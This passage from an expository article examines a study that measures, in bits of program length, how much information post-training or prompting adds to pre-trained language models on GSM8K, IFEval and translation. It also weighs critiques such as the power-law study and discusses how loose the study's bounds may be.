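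This is also the same kind of comparison as the one for Llama 3 8B. The starting score is low because an empty prompt doesn't indicate what kind of answer to produce, and much of the rise to 72.2% presumably comes from giving answers in the right form.

On translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the models reached their best scores only with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. IFEval checks only the form of a reply, so learning its formats seems to have taken far more information than bringing out the models' mathematical ability. Part of the reason may be that its instructions vary so much, from banned commas to minimum word counts, while every GSM8K problem asks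 for the same kind of answer.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, the best score they could get from Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1%. After pre-training it was 67.6%, but reaching that score took a program of about 5 million bits. For the post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better than shorter ones. They conclude that pre-training makes a good score possible and that post-training lets a much shorter program reach it.

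That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the post-training data for both model families included GSM8K's training problems, or questions derived from them, and data designed for IFEval. A model already trained on such examples needs less information to do well on the test, so some of the reduction is specific to these benchmarks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raise this point, and they repeated the comparison on translation and on a test of logical inference to separate the effect. They published the results as plots.

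Second, they count only the first stage of each developer's training as pre-training. A middle stage followed, using 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 150 billion for Olmo3. The change they attribute to post-training therefore probably includes the effect of this additional text.

### The reply to the power-law study

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reject the power-law study's reading of the hypothesis, which is that a few examples should bring a model to its best score. Their definition includes a target score because some tasks may need little information to reach a good score but a very large amount to reach an especially high one.

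Their own results fit this. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits and 78.4% with one of 1.2 million bits, about the size of a photograph. Making the program about 275 times as long added 6.2 points, and even longer programs brought no substantial improvement.

The fitted curve for Llama-3-8B is a harder test because it comes from the critics' data. On that curve, the first 100 examples give 57% of the full training set's accuracy. Reaching 80% of that accuracy takes about 1,360 examples, and reaching 90% takes about 3,350, almost half the dataset. Judged by fine-tuning alone, a good score isn't especially easy to reach.

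But a program can also be a prompt, and Meta's few-shot score of 57.2% is 92% of the 62.4% reached with the full training set. Olmo3-32B reached the same share of its best score with a short program. Despite the differences in testing, it seems likely that a few examples in the prompt can improve the score as much as thousands of training examples do with Raghavendra and colleagues' recipe. Their power law describes how quickly one method of fine-tuning improves the score, and that improvement can be slow even when the model is missing little information. The reply therefore succeeds on this point, and the power law and the hypothesis can both be true.

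The reply also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Nearly every learning curve rises quickly and then flattens, so there will almost always be some respectable score that takes little information to reach. To test the hypothesis, someone would have to set a maximum program length and a minimum score in advance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose either number, so they study the whole trade-off between length and score, which makes their version of the hypothesis a matter of degree.

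The best score that any program got from the pre-trained SmolLM3 model on GSM8K was 58.4%, even with all 395,000 training examples available. After post-training, the model reached 82.8%. The threshold therefore matters, because pre-training had supplied what was needed to reach 55% but not 80%. The 24-point difference is the study's best candidate for ability that the base model couldn't show, although the gain may have come from the middle stage of training or from better training data.

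The reply also doesn't address one of the critics' main findings. Raghavendra and colleagues found that formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Program length measures how much information a change needs, but not what that information does. An instruction to check every line of a calculation takes no more bits than one to use bullet points, though the first changes how the model solves problems and the second changes only how the answer looks.

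Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond more directly to another critique, made in 2025 by R. Chen, Perin and colleagues, who defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can show when training changes only its final layer. That layer turns internal activity into token probabilities. Training it alone didn't produce good results on GSM8K, so Chen and colleagues concluded that tuning for reasoning changes more than superficial knowledge. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the method to Olmo3-7B, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than others they had tried. A small change can involve other layers too, so the method's poor results are weak evidence about how much information tuning adds.

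### How far the measured lengths can be trusted

Every program length in the study is an upper bound. A program of 4,358 bits proves that 4,358 bits are enough, but a shorter one may exist. The researchers also tried combining training data with a few adjustable weights, but couldn't improve on their best results. They don't know whether they failed because the bounds are tight or because the attempt was poor.

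At least one of the bounds is very loose. SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its weights, so the best program apparently stored a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. But the dataset used to train that copy compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the training should produce nearly the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. The researchers did try programs that trained on the full dataset, but with a different pair of learning rates, which may be why they didn't find this shorter program.

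The example also shows that program length does not reflect computing time. A program that trains for days counts as short if its data compress well. Developers who want to know how much tuning they need would have to measure training time separately.

The programming language also matters for very short programs. Changing it can add or remove a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for a program of a million bits but could be a large part of one with 4,358. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and don't count the code in its libraries. They note that someone could abuse this rule by hiding an entire solution in a library, and say they avoided this.

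A bigger gap is that nobody knows how to estimate the length of the shortest program that does a task like school mathematics without a model. The hypothesis is that tasks are complex without a model and become simple given one, so this length should be large. It is also needed to measure how much information a model supplies, which is this length minus the length of the shortest program with the model. The score of 1.1% from randomly initialised weights suggests that the length without a model is large, but it shows only that the programs the researchers tried didn't work.
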